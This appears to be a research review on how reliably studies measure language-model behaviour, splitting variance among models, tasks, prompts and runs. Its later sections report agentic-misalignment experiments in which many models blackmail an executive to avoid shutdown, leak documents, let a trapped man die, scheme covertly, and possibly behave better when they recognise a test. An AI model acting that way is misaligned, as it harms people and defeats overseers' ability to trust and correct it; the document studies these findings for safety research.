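An estimate of 87.6% would mean little if the same calculation gave high values when the method had no effect, so Hung simulated 200 studies with the same numbers of models, methods, outcomes and repeats as the real one. Each simulated model had a single fixed profile that all five methods measured, so the methods could disagree only because of imprecise measurement. For example, each score from the choice methods used 30 comparisons, while each score from the cost scales used only five levels.

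In the null simulations, the calculation still attributed an average of 27.8% of the model-specific variance to the method. This share was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. The observed 87.6% is far above that range, so imprecision may explain some of it but not all. The estimate also stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one method, any one model, or four outcomes that did not fit the verbal scale well.

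The simulation doesn't show why the methods disagree. They may measure different things, or one may contain a mistake. Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal cost scale himself, and both negative correlations in his results involve that scale. He checked the direction of the scores before collecting data but acknowledges that this doesn't fully rule out a reversed scale.

### Missing models and uneven outcomes

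The calculation requires a score in every cell, and three of the eight models did not meet that requirement. Hermes, a model built on Llama 3.1, gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the requests, and often failed because it reached the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the requests and gave an exchange rate of zero for every outcome, which left no profile to standardise. Llama 3.1 70B also lacked some scores. Hung dropped all three, so the components describe only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

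Excluding Claude may have lowered the model's share. The profiles of the five remaining models, averaged over methods, correlated with each other at between 0.62 and 0.95, so these models differed little. Claude's profile correlated with any other model's at no more than 0.54. A more varied set of models could have produced a larger model–outcome component and a higher coefficient from the same five methods.

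The coefficient also varies widely by outcome. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, only human oversight exceeded 0.80, with a coefficient of 0.894. The coefficient was 0.769 for receiving criticism, 0.746 for the properties of a successor model and 0.305 for shutdown. The estimated model component was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation.

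Because of the standardisation, the result for human oversight means that models reliably differ in how they place oversight relative to the other outcomes. The estimate is based on five models and has no published interval. It is also the highest of 15 uncertain estimates, and the highest of such a group tends to be too high. Data collection took 102 minutes, and Hung recorded his hypotheses in his own repository instead of a public registry. The study is a useful demonstration of the method, but its figures need replication.

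### Safety benchmarks and scaffolds

The physician David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* has much more data. He tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 responses, each scored as safe or unsafe, and divided the variation as follows:

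| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model–benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold–benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model–scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The remainder includes much more than run noise. Each benchmark has between 500 and 817 questions, and the analysis has no separate term for the question, so differences in difficulty between questions on the same benchmark all fall into the remainder. Yes-or-no outcomes also make all the other shares small, as the earlier calculation for constraint violations showed.

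Scaffolds can still lower safety despite their 0.5% share. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers, lowered the overall safety rate by 7.3 percentage points. The other two scaffolds lowered it by less than 1 point each. On sycophancy, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8 points, while the average across models rose by 0.4 points. Opposite shifts like these largely cancel out in the scaffold's main effect.

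Gringras also calculated the generalizability coefficient cited earlier to show the uncertainty of small samples (0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879). He used the average safety rates of five models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy data. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of what he calls the total random variance, so which model looks safest depends heavily on the benchmark. In research on agents, where benchmarks correspond to kinds of task, model rankings could depend on the task in the same way.

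The coefficient depends on which data are included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0.00 when no data are excluded. All three intervals include zero. Gringras projects that even 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the original estimate only to 0.51.

His study also shows how much the denominator matters, because it yields at least four figures for the model's part:

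- The model accounts for 1.5% of the total sum of squares for single responses. This figure is too generous to the model, because its sum of squares also picks up interactions and chance.
- As a variance component, the model's effect is about 0.0007. The total variance of single responses is about 0.19, so the share is less than 0.4%.
- The model's share of the "total random variance" is roughly 6% to 8%, if that total consists of the components that involve the model. It can't include the average differences between benchmarks, which alone are several times too large.
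- The model accounts for 25% of the variance expected between the models' averages over four benchmarks and four scaffolds, which is the generalizability coefficient.

The 1.5% figure is based on all six models and the others on five, but most of the differences come from how the model's share is defined. The figures vary enough that quoting only the smallest or the largest could support opposite conclusions about how much models matter.

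### Answer format and scoring rules

Changing the answer format had large effects in Gringras's study. In a separate experiment, he gave five models 220 questions in a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version. The results, averaged over the models, were:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
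| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. It was GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one.

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences of about 5 to 20 points reflect both format and scoring. Gringras attributes the differences to measurement and does not claim that the models became safer or less safe.

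The scoring rule can change a finding even when the responses stay the same. An earlier version of the study used keywords to detect refusals. When Gringras compared this method with a language-model judge on 11,622 responses, the two agreed poorly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In another test, a scoring program counted the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as answer option I. After he fixed the program, the gap between two agent frameworks fell from 48 points to 15.

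The same risk arises in agent studies when software or a language model decides whether an agent broke a constraint. If a study uses only one scoring rule, that rule is a hidden facet with a single condition. A model whose writing style triggers the rule will appear to have a trait.

### Brand answers and cultural values

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages from three AI providers. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in sentiment, provider for 1.6%, brand for 1.5% and the 15 prompts for 1.1%. The remaining 69.3% combined interactions between these factors with chance variation. The prompts asked for different things, so their share doesn't measure the effect of rewording.

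The language share depended almost entirely on English, which made up an eighth of the answers but received 591 of the 668 negative scores. Without English, the language share fell to 5.1%. The sentiment classifier may have caused this, because its developers had fine-tuned it on tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of those languages in the study. Żatuchin could not tell whether the English answers were really more negative. Removing English cut the variance due to brand by almost half, but the total variance fell by a larger proportion, so the brand share rose from 1.5% to 2.2%.

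A study of cultural values used a ratio instead of shares. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models, most of them small and open. They used 30 wordings of the system prompt, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and 10 random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation between seeds + standard deviation between wordings) ÷ standard deviation between models

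The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that gave valid results, and its median was 0.87. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that many claims about a model's cultural position are unreliable. But even at a ratio of 1, the model's share is between 50% and 67%, depending on how the noise is split between seeds and wordings. If all the noise comes from one source, the noise variance equals the variance between models, so the model's share is 50%. If seeds and wordings contribute equally, each has half the standard deviation between models and a quarter of the variance, so the model's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 67%. At the median ratio, the share is between 57% and 73%.

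These figures are rough. The commercial models answered the different wordings at their default temperature, so the variation between wordings includes some chance. The seed test showed no variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its interface has no seed setting, and the true noise may be larger.

### The shares side by side

The table lists each study's figure for the model and the total that the figure refers to.

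| Study and score | Model's part | Total that the share refers to | Largest other source in that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 41% | Variance of single responses to one task under 10 prompts | Prompt, 36% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality for the baseline prompt and minor variations (recalculated) | About 67% | Variance of single responses to one task under 5 prompts | Runs, about 18% |
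| Haase and colleagues, fluency | 51% | Variance of single responses to one task under 10 prompts | Runs, 34% |
| Hung, preference profile | 2.7% (model–outcome) | Variance of single standardised scores | Repeats, 31% |
| Hung, preference profile | 12.4% (model–outcome) | Model–outcome and three-way components only | Three-way, 87.6% |
| Gringras, safe or unsafe | 1.5% | Sum of squares of single responses | Remainder, 77.6% |
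| Gringras, average safety rates | Roughly 6–8% (calculated) | Components that involve the model | Model–benchmark, 58.8% |
| Żatuchin, sentiment | 1.6% (provider) | Variance of single scores in eight languages | Remainder, 69.3% |
| Nguyen and Ahmad, survey answers | 57–73% (calculated from the median ratio) | Variance between models, wordings and seeds for one question | Not separated |

The model's share is highest in studies that analysed one task or question at a time, and much lower in those that pooled several benchmarks or kinds of request. In an analysis of one task, the model's share includes its interaction with that task, and differences between tasks can't add to the total variance. The model could therefore explain half of the variance in a goal-pursuit study with one scenario and a few per cent in a study with twenty, even if both tested the same agents.

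The model's share tends to be larger when the models compared are more diverse, as the effects of including Gemini 3 Pro and losing Claude suggest. The share is therefore not a property of language models in general. A researcher who compares the latest models from three leading companies may find a small share, then a large one after adding a few old or small models, even though the new models are just as predictable as before.

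A broader set of prompts, by contrast, raises the prompt's share. In the creativity study, keeping only the baseline prompt and its minor variations cut that share from 36% to about 10%. Hung's methods differed even more than reframings usually do, because each one asked for a different kind of answer. His 87.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how much a paraphrase would change an agent's conduct.

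Chance accounts for less of the total variation when each score averages many outputs. A safe-or-unsafe score for a single response is very noisy, whereas an originality score averages about 48 ideas, which removes much of the chance variation before the analysis begins. If Haase and colleagues had scored one idea per response, the share due to runs would have been larger and the model's share smaller.

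Differences between models count as signal or as error depending on what a study is trying to measure. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from seven providers to measure the same set of texts. For sentiment, 74% of the variance came from the texts. The other 26% came from differences between models and from how each model scored particular texts, and it counted as error. A researcher studying the models would treat that 26% as signal and the 74% as differences in task difficulty.

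A claim that one model pursues goals harder than another is about the models' average levels over many tasks. Only Gringras's reliability analysis compares those levels with the models' interactions across several tasks, and its interval includes almost every possible value. Hung's standardisation removes the average levels, Haase and colleagues had only one task, Nguyen and Ahmad analysed each question separately, and Żatuchin did not separate interactions from chance.

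## What do agent studies show about goal pursuit across models, tasks and instructions?

Researchers do not appear to have published a full variance decomposition of goal-pursuit intensity, which would divide the variation in scores among models, tasks, prompts and runs. But several agent studies have varied some of these factors. They found very large differences between models, with some causing harm in almost no runs and others in nearly every run. How often a model caused harm could also depend heavily on the scenario and on what the agent was told about its permissions, and some models were far more sensitive to these changes than others.

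### What each study varied

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models four tasks in a simulated world of blocks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested only two models on four kinds of resource task, with ten runs of each.

A 2026 experiment with 22 models from nine developers comes closest to a full design. It used three scenarios from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, in which an agent can protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an executive, leaking confidential documents, or canceling an emergency call and letting a trapped man die. It also used five versions of the instructions. The baseline added nothing, and the other four added a safety rule, a notice that staff would review the agent's actions, a notice that nobody would, or a statement that all strategies were acceptable.

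They collected about 7,000 responses, 100 for each combination they tested, so they covered roughly 70 of the 330 possible combinations. Their write-up is informal, and a single language model classified the responses, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. But with 100 runs per combination, chance alone can't explain differences of 50 percentage points.

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) covered far more situations. They used language models to generate 2,500 candidate scenarios, removed the unsuitable ones and tested 21 models. Each scenario contains a reason why the agent might do something harmful, but no instruction to do so.

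Another experiment looked at scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal its operators do not want. It used four realistic settings and varied the prompt, the agent's tools, the stakes and the amount of oversight.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Changes to the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | 8 | 4, all with blocks | Encouragement or discouragement, for one model on one task |
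| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | 2 | 4 | One hint, on one task |
| 22-model experiment | 22 | 3, with 10 models on all three | 5 versions |
| Chen and colleagues | 21 | Selected from 2,500 candidates | Persona, apparent reality, safety prompts |
| Scheming experiment | Several | 4 | Invented prompts and prompts from real products |

The changes to the instructions are all reframings or close to it. These studies therefore say little about paraphrases.

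### A stable order in the world of blocks

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness relative to ability and found that their models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model.

One of the four tasks is the tower-building task described earlier. In another, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers that are as equal as possible. In the third, the model also has to build the towers. There is a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt appears in the feedback. The last task combines everything, so the model has to measure, plan and build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

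The four tasks overlap, which makes the models more likely to rank in a similar order on each. A model that stops measuring too early loses points on two of them, and the combined task reuses the steps of the other three. Everitt and colleagues describe the order as roughly the same across tasks, which isn't precise enough to work out how much of the goal pursuit comes from the model.

The researchers also measured persistence in two other ways. In one test, a tower fell during building and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models ranked in the same order as in the main results, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight. In the other test, the model's only job was to estimate a block's height, and the researchers counted how many times it measured the block. Ranking the models by median count gave nearly the same order as the main tasks, but the mean fitted much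 less well because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

The models' effort also depended on the task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job, and the larger job's longer text did not explain the drop. The effect of the task also varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a requested tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower.

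All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The stable order may therefore not hold for the reasoning models that many agents now use. Everitt and colleagues say the measure should ideally cover hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

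### Harmful scenarios change the order

The 22-model experiment shows a less stable order, even though its three scenarios also resemble each other. Ten models faced all three. These are the rates of harmful behaviour for nine of them under the baseline instructions:

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Letting a man die |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
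| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 98% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Ministral's blackmail rate comes from an earlier round of tests by the same researchers. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the top of the table, did harm in at least 86% of runs in every scenario, while the three models at the bottom almost never did. The order of the models in between depends on the scenario. Ministral 8B leaked documents more often than Gemma 3 12B but let the man die far less often. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest blackmail rate of all the models but leaked documents less often than either Ministral 8B or Gemma 3 12B.

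The method of mean squares can split the variance of these 27 rates, counting the last three models as zero throughout. A second calculation leaves those three models out:

| Source | Share with nine models | Share with six models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 75% | 47% |
| Scenario | Less than 1% | 1% |
| Model–scenario interaction | 24% | 51% |

The interaction includes only a little chance variation, because each rate is an average over 100 runs. For single runs, chance would account for about 25% of the variance with nine models and 41% with six. The model's share would be 57% with nine models and 28% with six.

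Leaving out the three harmless models changes the breakdown of variance a lot, because they never vary and differ so much from the rest. With all nine models, most of the variance reflects the gap between those that do harm and those that don't. Among the six that do, the particular pairing of model and scenario matters about as much as the model itself.

The scenario's own share is tiny because the three scenarios led to similar average rates, between 37% and 53%, though different models had high rates in different scenarios.

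These shares are rough. The generalizability coefficient for a ranking based on one scenario is 0.76 with nine models and 0.48 with six. If the scores were normally distributed, the 95% intervals would be about 0.44 to 0.93 and 0 to 0.89, but rates that cluster near 0% and 100% aren't, so the real uncertainty may be greater. The tenth model, Kimi K2.6, blackmailed in 71% of runs but let the man die in 4%, so including it would increase the interaction.

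Testing a model in only one scenario can make a lack of skill look like restraint. Qwen 2.5 7B had a blackmail rate of 0%, which the researchers at first attributed to limited ability, because the model could not carry out the plan coherently. But it leaked a document, which takes less planning, in almost half of its runs.

### Model versions

Models from the same developer can behave very differently. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs under the baseline instructions, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had reported a rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never blackmailed in the 22-model experiment. DeepSeek's rate rose with each generation, from 72% for DeepSeek Chat to 94% for V3.2, then 95% for V4 Flash and 99% for V4 Pro.

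The researchers believe that OpenAI and Anthropic have substantially reduced the behaviour. Whatever the reason, a result for one version of a model is poor evidence about the next. A general claim about "GPT" or "DeepSeek" would average over versions that score very differently on this measure.

### How models respond to the same instruction

The reframings also affected some models far more than others. Adding a safety rule had very different effects on six models that often blackmailed under the baseline instructions:

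| Model | Baseline | With the safety rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% | −85 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% | −82 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% | −35 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% | −21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | −14 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% | +2 points |

DeepSeek Chat had the lowest rate of the six models at baseline and the second highest with the safety rule. Splitting the variance of these 12 rates gives a model component slightly below zero, which means no model was reliably more harmful than the others under both versions of the instruction. The instruction and its interaction with the model each account for about half of the variance.

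Five other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, stayed at 0% or 1% under every instruction. Including them in the calculation raises the model's share from zero to 64%, while the interaction accounts for 27% and the instruction for 9%. Neither group is a random sample of models, so these figures only illustrate how much the model's share depends on which models are included, as it did in the creativity study.

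The largest difference between two versions of the instructions was 94 points, for Kimi K2.6, so a researcher who tested this model with only one version could have found a very low or a very high rate, depending on the version.

How to interpret these results depends on what each instruction allowed. The safety rule forbids harm, so a model that stops blackmailing has followed its instructions. The statement that all strategies are acceptable arguably permits harm, and it raised Ministral 8B's blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. Acting on that permission is dangerous, but it is also a form of obedience, as in the mandated version of the constraint-violation benchmark described earlier.

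The notices about review change neither the goal nor the permissions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when told to expect a review and in 95% when told to expect none. The model may behave better when it believes someone is watching, or it may take the mention of a compliance team as a hint to follow the rules. The researchers could not rule out either explanation. The notice had a much weaker effect than the explicit safety rule, which lowered the rate to 9%.

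An instruction's effect also depends on the scenario. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the safety rule cut leaking from 54% to 12% and deaths from 91% to 10–13%, but blackmail only from 99% to 64%. The permissive statement raised leaking to 100% and left deaths almost unchanged at 90%, which had little room to rise. Testing the safety rule only on leaking would have made it look more effective than it was.

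### Invented prompts and prompts from real products

In the scheming experiment, models almost never schemed without special prompts. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one of the four settings. The researchers also tested prompts with short added passages. Some passages they wrote to encourage agency and the determined pursuit of goals led to high rates of scheming, but passages taken from the prompts of real agent products rarely did.

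These results suggest that the average effect of a reframing depends greatly on how researchers choose the prompts. Prompts sampled from real products show more about what an agent is likely to do in use than prompts chosen for the most provocative wording, which show what it can be led to do. A prompt component estimated from the provocative passages would be much too large for ordinary deployments.

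Chen and colleagues also report that changing the agent's persona or how real the situation appeared strongly affected how often agents took a harmful action. Safety prompts gave unstable or limited protection, which fits the uneven effects of the safety rule in the 22-model experiment.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that sampling settings had only a marginal effect on the rate of harmful actions. Chance may still matter. If an agent does harm in 30% of runs at both a low and a high temperature, temperature doesn't affect the average rate of harm, but nobody can predict with certainty whether the agent will do harm in the next run.

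There is much less evidence on how reframing affects effort than on how it affects harmful behavior. Everitt and colleagues tested an encouraging and a discouraging statement on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a task that involved building a tall tower. The model did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than its skill at measuring would have allowed, so the lack of encouragement in the original prompt explains only part of the shortfall. The test doesn't show whether other models would respond in the same way.

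### Small changes to the situation

Some of the largest changes came from the agent's situation. In the scheming experiment, removing a single tool lowered the scheming rate from 59% to 7% in one case. More oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%, although it would be expected to deter an agent that wants to avoid detection.

Part of a scenario can also matter for one model and not for another. The blackmail scenario combines a threat to shut the agent down with a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Small models needed both pressures to blackmail more than rarely. When the researchers kept only the threat, these models blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs, but DeepSeek Chat still did so in 24%.

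The number of objectives made a similar difference in the resource tasks, where the runaway overshooting described earlier appeared only when the models had two levels to regulate. Pihlakas and Kuriakose made the two levels independent, so regulating one did not make the other harder to control. Yet the models sometimes stopped correcting one level, and in one trial they neglected both.

Giving a model more freedom can also affect its behavior. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, cites slot-machine experiments by Lee and colleagues in which language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes.

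These changes make it hard to distinguish a task from its variations. An agent may behave quite differently in two versions of a scenario that differ by one tool, even though most readers would consider them the same task. A study that uses only one version can't separate the effect of that detail from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

### Runs that begin well

The resource tasks show how behaviour changes during a run, which a single rate can't. In the GPT-4o mini trial that ended 10,978 units above the target, Pihlakas and Kuriakose mark intermittent overconsumption from step 8 and steady acceleration from step 31. In two other trials, they date the start of runaway consumption to step 42 and step 67. In the first of these, the level was one unit below its target at step 40 and 229 units above it at step 98, so a test that ended after 40 steps would have counted the run as a success.

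Test length therefore also affects the score. Runs that went wrong usually did not recover, so a longer test gives more runs time to fail and lets the failures grow. Two studies with the same model, task and prompt could report different amounts of run noise only because one stopped earlier.

Averages can also hide this kind of failure. In the task with diminishing returns, the agent can harvest ten units per step and gets the best reward by keeping two resources in balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it harvested only the first resource and finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. In another trial, GPT-4o mini harvested only the second resource from step 6 onwards, even though its prompt recommended balance, and finished with 125 units of the first and 1,105 of the second.

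If these had been two trials of the same agent, its average totals would have been about 600 and 630. The agent would seem well balanced, although it had neglected one resource in each trial. Pihlakas and colleagues give this as one reason to examine individual runs. They also note that failures begin at different steps and that successful runs partly hide failed ones in an average.

For this reason, Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected trials and report no overall failure rates. Their examples show that runaway consumption happens, but not how often. Even if they had reported a rate, ten trials would give only a rough estimate.

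The cause of the drift is still uncertain. The models may start to copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the current levels. If so, a model could keep repeating a small chance overshoot, and runs would grow further apart over time. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider other causes, such as a tendency to fall back on maximization or difficulty keeping track of two objectives.

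The problem also occurs outside these simple simulations. Pihlakas and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

### Did the steady models recognise the test?

The models that stayed near 0% in the 22-model experiment may have behaved well because they knew the situation was artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in its reasoning. The researchers could not see the OpenAI models' reasoning, so they could not check whether those models had noticed too. If these models act differently when they believe the consequences are real, their low rates may not carry over to deployment.

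The researchers instead favour the explanation that the models have learned a general principle. In all 100 runs under each instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described how the scenario was designed to manipulate it and explained why its own survival did not justify harming someone. It gave the same kind of answer when told in the prompt that nobody would review its actions. In 68% of its responses, GPT-5.5 considered taking advantage of the trapped man's situation, but it never did so.

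These observations make it less likely that the models failed to see the opportunity. They don't rule out that the models recognised the test, because a model can do that and still give sound moral reasons for its choice. The researchers agree that it would be useful to repeat the test with a system prompt closer to real deployment.

The low rates could greatly understate harm in real use if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises the test in 95% of runs and does no harm in those, but does harm in 20% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could be 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any of the five steady models behaves this way.

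Running the same scenarios more often would not help decide between the explanations. All three scenarios may look artificial in the same way, with no realistic scenario for comparison. The model's effect would then include its reaction to obvious tests, just as the variance between people in Brennan's example included their reaction to a single essay prompt. This possibility should be taken seriously because how real a scenario seemed had a strong effect in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

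Test recognition could also distort comparisons between models. If newer models are better at spotting tests, the fall from GPT-4.1's 91% to GPT-5.5's 0% may partly reflect that skill. But test recognition could fully explain the differences between recent models only if the latest DeepSeek and Gemini models either fail to notice the test or notice it and do harm anyway.

### Where the scenarios come from

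Researchers who study harmful goal pursuit usually build scenarios that give the agent a reason to cause harm. Chen and colleagues gave every scenario a possible motive for misbehaviour, a fact that could prompt it, a specific harmful action and a harmless alternative. The motives include avoiding oversight, gaining power, saving effort, resisting a shutdown and resolving a conflict between goals. An automatic check then removed scenarios that were implausible or contained harmful instructions.

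In this design, a harmless alternative always exists, so an agent that does harm can't have been forced into it. Obedience is also a less likely explanation than in tests that order the agent to reach a target, because nobody requests the harm. But the scenarios involve a temptation, and such situations are probably a small part of an agent's ordinary work.

Chen and colleagues score separately whether an agent considered the harmful action and whether it took it. A language model makes both judgements after reading the motive, the harmful action to look for and the agent's steps. In the 22-model experiment, Gemma 3 12B noticed the chance to blackmail and declined it in 67% of its responses, and went ahead in 28%, so a score based on what it considered would have made it look far more dangerous than one based on what it did.

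The choice of scenarios may partly explain why baseline rates were close to zero in the scheming experiment and above 90% for several models in the 22-model experiment. The two experiments also used different models and counted different behaviours, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of scenario choice alone. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents do harm in everyday use.

The selection of scenarios affects the share of variance explained by the model, as well as the rates of harm. Suppose that 90 out of 100 scenarios never lead to harm, and that in the other ten, model A does harm in 60% of runs and model B in 20%. A researcher who tests only those ten scenarios finds a gap of 40 percentage points, and the choice of model explains 17% of the variance of single runs. Across all 100 scenarios, the rates are 6% and 2%, and the choice of model explains 1% of the variance. Model A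 is three times as likely as model B to do harm in both cases, but judged by its share of the variance, the choice of model looks important in the first and almost irrelevant in the second.

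## How large must the model's share be before goal pursuit counts as a trait?

There is no fixed share above which goal pursuit counts as a trait. The model's share changes with the models, tasks and prompts in a study, and the share a researcher needs depends on the claim. A share of 5% can be enough to rank models if each is tested on enough tasks and wordings, but too small to predict what a model will do in one new case. A claim about one model's level, such as "this model takes 40% of the surplus on average", can be true even if the model's share is zero.

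### Where the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 come from

Researchers often accept a measure if its reliability is at least 0.70, or at least 0.80 when the score will decide something about an individual. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) traces the 0.70 to a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally, whose advice was stricter. Nunnally accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, where rough measures save time and energy. For basic research, which compares group averages and correlations, he considered 0.80 adequate. When an important decision depends on one person's exact score, he set a minimum of 0.90 and called 0.95 desirable.

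Lance and colleagues also checked how 11 journals cited the book between 2000 and 2004. Forty citations were for the 0.70 threshold, but only four of those concerned early research or developing a new scale. These thresholds are all rules of thumb, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is unimportant.

The thresholds apply to the score people will use, which is usually an average. In Brennan's writing test, differences between people explain 39% of the variance of single marks, but a score averaged over three prompts and two raters has a dependability coefficient of 0.68. Published figures for the model's share often describe single responses, so holding them to the 0.70 threshold would rule out measures that become reliable when researchers average the scores.

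### From a share to a number of observations

A short calculation converts a share into the number of observations that a reliable average requires. Set the total variance of a single score to 1 and call the model's share s. Averaging over k independent observations leaves the model's part unchanged and divides the rest by k, so the reliability R of the average is:

R = s ÷ [s + (1 − s)/k]

Multiplying both sides by the bracket gives Rs + R(1 − s)/k = s. Subtracting Rs leaves R(1 − s)/k = s(1 − R), and solving for k gives:

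k = R(1 − s) ÷ [s(1 − R)]

For a share of 5% and a reliability of 0.80, this is 0.80 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.20) = 76. The table gives k for other values, rounded to the nearest whole number:

| Reliability of the average | Share of 5% | Share of 18% | Share of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 44 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 76 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 171 | 41 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 361 | 87 | 44 |

The formula holds only if the observations are independent, with a new task, wording and run for each. In the invented study of surplus-taking, the model's share was 13%, so 26 such observations per model would give a dependability coefficient of 0.80. The design with 200 runs per model reached only 0.70 because those runs covered just 10 tasks and 5 prompts.

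Gringras's safety data show that a large number of responses can amount to far fewer independent observations. The model accounted for less than 0.4% of the variance of single responses. At 0.4%, the formula gives about 1,000 independent observations for a reliability of 0.80. Gringras had about 60,000 responses, but they came from four benchmarks, and his generalizability coefficient was 0.25.

The total used to calculate the model's share, s, has to match the claim. It includes differences in difficulty between tasks and prompts when the claim is about a model's absolute level, but not when the claim is about how models rank. In the invented study, leaving these differences out raises the share from 13% to 18% and lowers the number of observations needed from 26 to 18.

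### Ranking models

A reliability of 0.80 is a reasonable minimum for ranking a group of models in research, but it still allows many mistakes. Suppose a researcher picks two of the models at random and checks whether the one with the higher score also has the higher universe score, which is its average over all acceptable conditions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the order is right depends on the reliability:

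| Reliability | Chance that two random models are in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 93% |

A coin toss would order a pair of models correctly 50% of the time, so even a reliability of 0.50 carries some information. The figures are averages over all pairs. Models that are far apart are easier to order, while the order of two neighbours near the top of a ranking may be close to chance. Someone choosing between two models should therefore look at the difference between them and its margin of error, rather than the reliability coefficient for the whole group.

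### Stating one model's level

Reliability coefficients are a poor guide to how precisely a researcher knows one model's level, because they depend on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose a study measures every model's share of the surplus with a standard error of 0.05. If the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the reliability is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.90. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the reliability falls to 0.50, even though each model is measured just as precisely.

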